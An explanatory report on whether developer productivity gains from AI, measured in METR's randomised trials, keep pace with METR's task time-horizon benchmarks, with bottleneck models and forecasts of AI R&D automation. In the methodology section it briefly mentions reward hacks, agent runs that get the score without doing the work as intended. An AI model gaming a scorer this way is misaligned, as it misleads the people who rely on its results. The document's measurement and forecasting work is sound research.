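# Does measured developer uplift keep pace with AI benchmark progress?

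## What are developer uplift and task horizons, and how has each been measured?

Developer uplift is how much more a software developer gets done with AI than without it. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Researchers measure uplift by timing people at work, and time horizons by running agents on a fixed set of test tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has done the best-known work on both, and its 2025 results are hard to reconcile.

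METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is slightly more than a fivefold rise in nine months. Over the same year, METR ran two trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. In the repeat, which began in August with newer tools, METR estimated that returning developers took about 18% less time when they could use AI, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

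### Uplift trials and their units

An uplift trial randomly assigns tasks or people to work with or without AI and compares the results. In the control condition, also called "AI-disallowed", developers may not use AI. The assignment is random because developers left to choose would use AI where they expect it to help, which would mix the effect of AI with differences between the tasks. Each estimate comes with a confidence interval, usually at 95%, which is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. If the interval for a change in working time includes zero, the data are compatible with AI making no difference.

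Trials report their results in several units, which are easy to confuse. The time ratio is the time taken with AI divided by the time taken without it, and the speed-up is its inverse. For a percentage change in time *p*:

time ratio = 1 + *p*, and speed-up = 1 / (1 + *p*)

Taking 19% more time is a time ratio of 1.19 and a speed-up of 0.84x, which is a slowdown. An 18% saving is a time ratio of 0.82 and a speed-up of 1.22x. The speed-up therefore grew by a factor of about 1.45 between METR's two point estimates, while the horizon grew by a factor of more than 5. Because speed-up is the reciprocal of the time ratio, the ends of an interval swap when converted: a time ratio between 0.70 and 1.10 is a speed-up between 0.91x and 1.43x. Percentage savings also make large effects look more alike than speed-ups do, since a 50% saving is a speed-up of 2x, 75% is 4x and 90% is 10x. None of these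 units measures value uplift, the change in the worth of what a person produces.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, because models soon get nearly everything right and a harder test with a different scale is needed. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR addressed this problem in its original paper of March 2025. No single benchmark was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined three, using human working time as a common scale. One has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. RE-Bench, at the other end of the range, is a set of machine-learning research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. A larger collection called HCAST covers most of the range between them.

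METR gets those times by paying contractors to attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. This happens mostly with long tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

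To test an agent, METR connects a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. The agent attempts each task six times in independent runs, with limits on time and on text processed. Software and human reviewers check for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent got the score without doing the work as intended.

The result for each agent is a success rate on tasks of known human length. METR fits a logistic curve to these points, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the horizon and *k* for the steepness of the fall, one can write it as:

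probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, and that is the 50% time horizon.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve falls gradually. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of spring 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Naam puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. With these round numbers, *k* is 1, so each halving of task length doubles the odds of success, from even at 16 hours to two to one at 8 and four to one at 4. The same curve gives a 99% chance of success on a task of about ten minutes.

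The horizon measures task difficulty, and the time an agent spends working is usually several times shorter. An agent does not have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series and its doubling time

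The table below lists the main points of the series. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which described METR's chart in April. The interval for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which credits the news site The Decoder.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
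| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | METR, January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | Metavert |

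The last two rows are not strictly comparable with those above them, because on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note, reports that the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 2.25x on the printed figures, and would be 2.8x if the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 figure by the full 20%. Both are small compared with the width of the intervals. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

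The horizon's doubling time depends on which years are fitted and which tasks are in the suite. The original paper reported a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025, and the January 2026 revision left that long-run figure at 196 days. The revised figure is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the recent speed came from the revision itself, since the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days under the old suite. METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and with the new tasks the horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

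Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Over one year, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, four months by 8, and 89 days by 17. The doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 works out at 3.7 months, so the four-month figure is the closest published one for a comparison with trials run in 2025.

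### Objections, and METR's replies

In May 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's task collection but called the premise of rating tasks by human completion time flawed. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he describes how METR rated a payment-processing exercise at 23 hours and 37 minutes because experts took that long to complete it. Completion time doesn't show whether a task takes a day because it is intricate or because it is tedious. METR partly addresses this by requiring each task to be a coherent unit that nobody could split among many workers, so a thousand one-hour problems count as one-hour problems.

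A year later Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar for software, and that the graph covers only software work. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher reliability. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. This is a fair defence of the growth rate, but it doesn't show how useful a given horizon is to someone who needs the work done correctly.

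Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the fullest critique, starts from differences between test tasks and real ones that METR itself had listed. In the test tasks, a program scores the answers, no other agents interfere, mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and the environment is static. When METR ranked its tasks by "messiness", no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is old, but the objection has persisted and METR largely accepts it. In March 2026, METR researchers reported in the organization's *Notes* that they had asked maintainers of software projects to judge AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

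Witkin also criticizes the human times. He estimates that METR had about three per task, from people it recruited mainly through its staff's contacts. METR paid them $50–100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so most had reason to work slowly. They also lacked relevant background. When METR compared contractors with its own engineers on issues from its codebase, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. METR agrees that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, and advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

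METR's main defence is that the trend would hold even if every task time were wrong by a factor of ten. That is true if the error is the same for all tasks, because multiplying every horizon by a constant does not change the doubling time. Witkin answers that the error probably grows with task length, since specialists may save little time on a five-minute task and a great deal on a day-long one. If true time rose only as the 0.8 power of measured time, a doubling time of four months would become five. This would slow the trend without flattening it, and only a much stronger distortion would reduce a fivefold rise to the 1.45x between the two trials.

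He also points to contamination, the chance that a task's solution was in a model's training data. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling the tasks and the agents' runs, so the intervals in the table don't include uncertainty about the human times and are, if anything, too narrow.

Other benchmarks partly support the recent acceleration, but they are not independent evidence of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models directly on success. Epoch, a research institute, also publishes a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a forum essay, argues that the index and the time horizon may both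 have sped up in 2024 because they share a measurement flaw, since people design benchmarks around the models available at the time.

### The update of November 2026

By spring 2026 the suite had too few tasks that the best models failed. Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR's chart has since carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on publicly available models and the abilities that bear on AI research and development. It reports a new index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon, and its appendices describe how METR estimates task difficulty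 and models the index.

The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, credits The Information and puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be 7.5 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ten months earlier. That increase fits a doubling every three to four months, but the week is a round, third-hand figure, and the two horizons are based on different sets of tasks. The comparison shows no sign so far of the slowdown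 that the LessWrong post predicted.

Results were much weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. Staff considered none of them useful. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the staff's verdict, unless a design can narrowly meet a quality standard and still be useless to the people who would run it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

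These exercises show one reason measurement is getting harder. A program can score a thousand coding runs overnight, but an expert has to read an evaluation design to score it, and experts may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

Long tasks bring a different problem, which is the work needed to measure how long people take to complete them. In the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, one commenter says that several researcher-years went into the incomplete set of human times behind HCAST and RE-Bench. The commenter expects tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time, and also less valid, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained. Earlier in 2026, a member of METR's staff wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they doubted colleagues could make software tasks hard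 enough to find the true horizon through the end of the year. The November suite partly addresses that doubt, though it relies largely on estimated times.

The other open question is how the horizon relates to ordinary work. Naam compared horizons projected from benchmarks with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The projected horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR had expected some gap, since people who know a field work faster than contractors new to it, but Naam puts the expected gap at tenfold at most. His comparison is weaker because METR had not measured the projected horizons directly, and he inferred them from scores on Epoch's index.

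OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Agents improved quickly but still failed on most tasks of this length, which the benchmark series had passed in late 2025. The developers in METR's trials worked in codebases they knew well, on tasks closer to OpenAI's research tasks than to those in the horizon suite.

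## How much should uplift rise when the task horizon doubles?

Between METR's two 2025 trials, the task horizon grew more than fivefold and the estimated speed-up grew by a factor of 1.45. Whether uplift is falling behind depends on how much it should rise each time the horizon doubles. "Keeping pace" can mean that the speed-up doubles whenever the horizon does, or that each doubling of the horizon cuts working time by the same percentage, however small. It can also mean that uplift rises as much as a model predicted in advance for a given gain in capability.

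Proportional growth is the easiest to test because it predicts large effects. If uplift had grown proportionally from 0.84x in early 2025, it would have reached about 4.5x by the end of the year, cutting working time by 78%. The repeat trial's estimate of an 18% cut is strong evidence against proportional growth.

Testing whether uplift rises by a constant amount with each doubling requires several models and many participants. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. Task time fell by about 8% for each year of model progress. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, as METR found for models since 2023, that is about 3% per doubling. In an earlier trial with 300 translators, reported in Merali (2024), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a tenfold increase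 in the computing power used to train a model made the work 12.3% faster. In the 2025 trial, the same increase reduced task time by 6.3%. Neither trial involved software developers, and participants in the later one could use only a chat window, so its results probably understate the effect of coding agents.

Steps of that size would be hard to detect in a developer trial. In a reanalysis titled *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) calculates that METR's first trial, with 246 tasks and 16 developers, could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks and proportionately more developers.

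### The bottleneck formula

Proportional growth was never likely, because AI speeds up only part of a developer's work. Suppose the work takes one unit of time without AI, and AI makes a share *s* of it *g* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *s*, and the faster part now takes *s* / *g*. Dividing the old time by the new gives:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *g*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large *g* becomes, the total speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *s*). If AI can help with 30% of the work, the maximum is 1.43x, and at 60% it is 2.5x.

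A longer horizon mainly raises *s*, by an amount that depends on how long a developer's tasks are. For example, a developer who works 40 hours a week might, without AI, spend four hours a week on tasks of each of six lengths: 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour, two hours, four hours and eight hours (one eight-hour task every two weeks). The other 16 hours go to meetings, design decisions and longer projects, which no agent can take over. With a horizon of one hour, the developer can delegate 12 hours, or 30% of the week. After three doublings, the horizon is eight hours and the delegable share is 60%.

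If delegated work takes a tenth of the time, the week's work shrinks to 29.2 hours at the one-hour horizon and 18.4 hours at the eight-hour horizon. The speed-up rises from 1.37x to 2.17x, a 1.6-fold increase for an eightfold longer horizon. Even if agents did their share instantly and perfectly, the 16 hours of work not delegated at the eight-hour horizon would remain.

These numbers are invented, and a different mix of tasks would give a different answer. A developer with no tasks between one and eight hours long would have nothing new to delegate after three doublings. One who mostly did four-hour tasks would see little change for two doublings and then a large change.

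### The costs of delegating

Tenfold is generous, because it leaves out most of what the developer has to do. Lijo divides the time an AI-assisted task takes into specifying it, waiting for the result, checking it and repairing what is wrong. If the first three steps take a quarter as long as doing the task by hand, the speed-up cannot exceed 4x, even if the result needs no repair.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, shows how much review time can reduce the speed-up from AI. It considers an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task themselves if the draft is unsatisfactory. On the benchmark's figures, as Lijo reports them, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. GPT-5 writes the draft in about 4.5 minutes, which is the basis of OpenAI's claim that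 models can be roughly 100 times faster than experts. With review included, the speed-up is at most 3.56x, even if fixing a bad draft takes no time. It falls to 1.12x if the expert tries the model once and redoes the 61% of tasks where the draft isn't better than their own work.

The same costs change the developer's week. Suppose that specifying, waiting and checking together take 25% of a task's normal time, and that the developer redoes every failure by hand. With a success rate of *p*, the average delegated task then takes this fraction of its normal time:

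0.25 + (1 − *p*)

For a task as long as the 50% horizon, delegating takes on average 0.75 times as long as doing the task by hand, a speed-up of only 1.33x. At an 80% success rate, it takes 0.45 times as long, a speed-up of 2.2x. At success rates below 25%, delegating takes longer than doing the task by hand.

The table below applies this to the whole week. It uses Claude Mythos Preview's success rates of 50% on tasks as long as the horizon, 67% on tasks half as long and 80% on tasks a quarter as long. The last column is for a developer who delegates only tasks within the 80% horizon.

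| 50% horizon | Share of week within it | Speed-up, delegated work 10x faster | Speed-up with costs and failures | Same, delegating only within the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 1.37x | 1.14x | 1.06x |
| 2 hours | 40% | 1.56x | 1.23x | 1.13x |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1.82x | 1.34x | 1.23x |
| 8 hours | 60% | 2.17x | 1.49x | 1.35x |

With overhead and failures included, an eightfold longer horizon raises the speed-up by a factor of 1.3. The cautious developer is always two doublings behind in what they delegate, or about eight months at the recent pace. In this example caution slows the developer down, because even a task with a 50% chance of success is worth trying. Caution makes sense when a missed error would be serious, or when the developer cannot easily tell whether the agent has succeeded.

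The table gives horizons in the developer's own working time, while METR measures them in the time taken by contractors new to the code. METR's own engineers were at least five times faster than those contractors. For a developer who is five times faster, a METR horizon of eight hours corresponds to about an hour and a half of their own time, which is between the first two rows. The horizon goes through the same number of doublings but starts much lower.

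Checking time may also fall only slowly as error rates drop. In Lijo's mathematical model, each tenfold drop in the error rate reduces checking by the same amount, about 11.5 minutes if an error takes five minutes to find on average. When Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers rather than people, average effort rose with the stated error rate, but nearly every reviewer checked either everything or nothing. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect more than the formula.

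### Forecasters' estimates

The most direct estimate of how uplift grows with task horizon comes from a game that Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, ran with three colleagues. For two hours they acted out two days of their own work, imagining that they had agents with a 200-hour horizon, about 17 times longer than the best at the time. Most thought they had worked three to five times faster than with their real agents. Using the threefold figure, Kwa calculated that speed-up grows as the 0.39 power of the horizon, or about 31% per doubling. A fivefold figure would give an exponent of 0.57 and a gain of 48% per doubling. Kwa puts little weight on the estimate, which is based on guesses about agents that didn't exist. As referee, he also decided whether the imagined agents succeeded on tasks that were hard to verify.

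The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to use METR's time horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. But nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so the group's mid-2026 update gave most weight to uplift itself. The update assumes that the gain over working without AI (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that uplift for engineers at AI companies is 2x today and would be 20x at Automated Coder, with the gain doubling every five months. The gain would have to grow 19-fold, from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months.

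Evidence for these values is thin. For current uplift, Kokotajlo treats METR's repeat trial as a lower bound because it probably missed the developers who benefit most. He also considers a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4x and another researcher's private estimate of 1.7x. The growth rate comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, where reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, though the earlier survey covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent. At that rate, the gain doubles every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

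METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Kwa's forecasting model, which has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It leaves out the time horizon because Kwa considers the measure too poorly defined for this use. It is based on effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI model multiplied by improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, the share *f* of AI research and development that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The speed-up is 1 / (1 − *f*), which is the bottleneck formula with automated work taking no time.

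The two approaches turn out to be closely related. Let *C* be effective compute, divided by the level at which AI can do half the work, and let *v* set how quickly automation follows capability. The S-curve and the bottleneck formula then combine into:

speed-up − 1 = *C*^*v*

When effective compute grows exponentially, so does (speed-up − 1), which matches the AI Futures Project's assumption. The model sets *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026, a speed-up of 1.33x to 2x, and *v* between 0.24 and 0.67. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, so (speed-up − 1) doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range. METR describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around, and suggests that repeated uplift studies could help estimate *v*.

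Neither rule can start from METR's first trial, because its speed-up of 0.84x makes (speed-up − 1) negative, and doubling that would predict a worse slowdown. The next table instead starts from a speed-up of 1.2x, which works under every rule, and follows it through a year in which the horizon rises eightfold.

| Rule | Speed-up after a year | Time saved compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional growth | 9.6x | 90% |
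| Kwa's game: horizon to the power 0.39 | 2.7x | 63% |
| AI Futures Project: gain doubles every 5 months | 2.1x | 51% |
| Kwa's simpler model: gain doubles every 5 to 14 months | 1.4x to 2.1x | 27% to 53% |

Running one trial at the start of the year and another at the end could distinguish between some of these predictions. On Lijo's figures for the first METR trial, two independent trials of that size could reliably detect a change in speed-up by a factor of about 1.37, such as a rise from 1.2x to 1.65x. They would easily detect proportional growth and would usually detect a rise to 2.1x, but they would often miss a rise to 1.4x and could not reliably distinguish 2.1x from 2.7x. Finding no growth would therefore count against the faster forecasts but not against the slow end of Kwa's range.

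### How uplift could jump late

Small gains now do not rule out large ones later. In the bottleneck formula, raising the automated share from 60% to 65% lifts the ceiling from 2.5x to 2.9x, while raising it from 90% to 95% lifts the ceiling from 10x to 20x. If the remaining obstacles share a cause, such as agents' unreliability on long tasks, they could disappear together, and trials would show modest uplift until shortly before that happened.

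The forecasters disagree about whether AI will eventually do every coding task. In Kwa's simpler model, the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks, so it uses a curve that would level off above 100%. This lets the automated share reach 100%, with growth speeding up towards the end. But one of its forecasters warns that the trend may slow if agents' judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than their technical skill. The developer's 16 remaining hours include several kinds of work, so a single advance might not remove them all.

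Uplift could also jump if one person runs many agents at once, because the developer can work on other tasks instead of waiting and spends time on each task only to specify and check it. If that takes 10% of a task's normal time, one person could handle ten tasks in the time one used to take. METR reported in February 2026 that many developers already worked on several tasks at once with agents, which makes time per task a poor measure of their output.

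Attention would then become the bottleneck. Players in Kwa's game struggled to keep track of what their agents had built, and they ran into delays that no agent could shorten. Kwa sketched a future METR project that would take about 42 days, with only eight hours of agent work apart from running the tests. The rest would be spent on experiments, collecting data from people, and review. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could reduce some of these delays by predicting what reviewers would say, so researchers could fix problems before asking for a review.

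The bottleneck formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, Kwa (2026) compares it with a standard economic model in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.8x and the economic model gives 2.8x. Some developers in the repeat trial told METR (2026) that they chose different tasks when they had agents. A trial that fixes its task list in advance would miss any benefit from switching tasks, though some of the extra work may be worth little.

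## Why did the early-2025 trial find a slowdown while benchmark scores were rising?

In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, at a time when the best models could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The results differ partly because these developers knew their code unusually well, and partly because maintainers would send back some of the work that passes benchmarks.

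### The trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included a compiler for the programming language Haskell and scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library.

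Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split up longer ones so that most would take two hours or less. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then assigned the tasks at random, nearly all by a simulated coin flip. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. The tasks took two hours on average, so the trial covered about 490 hours of work, which cost roughly $74,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

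On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On control tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI, including code completion. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The trial ran from February to June 2025, but developers finished most tasks in February and March.

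The trial fixed its list of tasks in advance, which avoided a weakness of earlier field studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes. Those counts can rise because AI writes longer code, or because developers divide the same work into smaller pieces. One earlier experiment timed a fixed task, writing a simple web server in JavaScript, and found developers 56% faster with AI. But similar programs probably appeared often in the models' training data, and writing a new one has little in common with changing a ten-year-old codebase.

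To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log(time) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 for tasks where developers could use AI and 0 for the others. The forecast stands in for difficulty, so *β* compares tasks that developers expected to take equally long. The time ratio, e^*β*, was 1.19 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), or 19% more time with AI. Dividing the average times without correcting for difficulty gives 34% more, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

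The interval only just excludes no effect, and a method that also accounts for chance in which developers took part gives a somewhat wider one. The trial was also small, and small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. But a 20% time saving is far outside the interval, so the trial is better evidence that AI wasn't giving these developers a large speed-up than that it was slowing them by 19%.

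### What developers believed

Almost everyone expected a large speed-up. The researchers collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who knew the trial's design and the kind of projects involved. They also asked the developers for estimates before and after the trial.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
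| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

The developers' estimate after the study is the most important of these for later research, because by then they had worked both with and without AI. They still overstated their speed-up by a factor of about 1.5, and by almost 1.3 even if the true time ratio was at the favourable end of the interval.

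Developers judged task times fairly well. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. The trial calculated the slowdown from times that developers reported, and on the tasks where the researchers could check those times against screen recordings, both sources gave a slowdown of about 25%. Uplift is harder to judge than task time because a developer does each task only once and has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI.

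Developers may also think work takes less time with AI because it leaves them less tired. Some told the researchers that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. One participant, the maintainer of jsdom, a JavaScript version of much of a web browser, later said AI made repetitive tasks more engaging, like a game in which he tried to get the agent to do everything, but he didn't think it made those tasks faster.

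This problem affects every later survey that asks developers how much AI speeds them up. If developers always overstated their speed-up by a factor of 1.5, a reported 1.5x would mean no effect and a reported 3x would mean 2x, but the relative growth between two surveys would still be right. One trial can't show whether the error is constant, and it might well change as developers get used to AI or as agents take over more of the tedious work.

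Developers had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings (33% or more), and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they had forecast smaller savings. Their reports may therefore be a better guide to which tasks benefit most than to how much time AI saves overall.

### Why experienced developers were slower

The slowdown is odd because developers were free to ignore the AI, so at worst it should have made no difference. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: over-optimism about the AI, developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge about the project. Over-optimism explains why developers kept using the tools, and the other four explain why the tools slowed them down.

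Within the trial, AI slowed developers more on familiar tasks, where they had more experience with that type of task and less to look up. This comparison uses ratings that developers gave in advance for the later half of the tasks. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes are saved), thought that AI saved him three hours. Another said of the specialized code he maintained that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

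An expert often knows the solution before starting. Becker (2025) points out in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk given later that year, that the remaining work may then be little more than typing, so explaining the task to an AI adds a step. He also says that if an agent does the first part of a job, the developer may have to work out how it did so before doing the second. Doing both parts by hand can then be quicker, even if the agent is faster at the first.

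The evidence that project size contributed to the slowdown is weaker, since it comes from developers' own accounts and a comparison with earlier studies of small programs. Developers reported that AI made unwanted edits elsewhere in large files, which took time to find and remove.

Unreliable AI output is easier to document than other possible causes of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions they got from Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and starting again by hand.

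The screen recordings show where some of the time went. The researchers labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. On a task that takes 19% longer with AI, these add up to about 15% of the time the task would take without it, before counting the time spent writing prompts. That is nearly the size of the slowdown, although AI must also have saved some coding time. The labelled recordings were mostly of shorter tasks, so these shares are only a rough guide to the whole trial.

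Developers can also lose time by getting distracted while they wait for the AI. A participant who works on the code of an online forum wrote that he had often turned to social media while a prompt ran and stayed there well after it finished. He did this less during the study, when he was more conscientious. The jsdom maintainer likewise found that being recorded kept him from getting distracted.

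The last of the five explanations concerns unwritten knowledge, including standards that experienced contributors follow without thinking. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code an edit belongs. Another knew that a line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, and found such knowledge very hard to convey to a model. When the jsdom maintainer had the agent write many tests, it ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. Even after he refined his instructions, it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again.

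This evidence does not establish how much each factor contributed. The trial was too small to compare many subgroups reliably, and Becker and colleagues call their analysis speculative. The factors also overlap, since an unwritten rule causes the most trouble in a large project and is most obvious to a developer who has worked on that project for years.

### Could the experiment itself have caused the slowdown?

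Several possible faults in the trial are unlikely to explain the slowdown. Developers used AI in 3 of 54 recorded tasks where it was not allowed, and did not use it in about 16% of recorded tasks where it was allowed. Both would make the two conditions more alike and so make any effect look smaller. Developers who finished every assigned task were still slowed by 21%, so the result is unlikely to have come from people abandoning hard tasks in one condition. About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so the researchers had to estimate the review time. Adding an hour to each of these tasks in one condition and nothing in the other still left a slowdown of 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

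Hourly pay gave developers little reason to hurry. That would bias the comparison only if it affected the two conditions differently, for example if developers were more willing to let paid time pass while waiting for an agent. Becker saw no convincing sign of this in the recordings. Bonuses for speed would have had other problems, since developers could have earned them by splitting tasks or lowering their standards.

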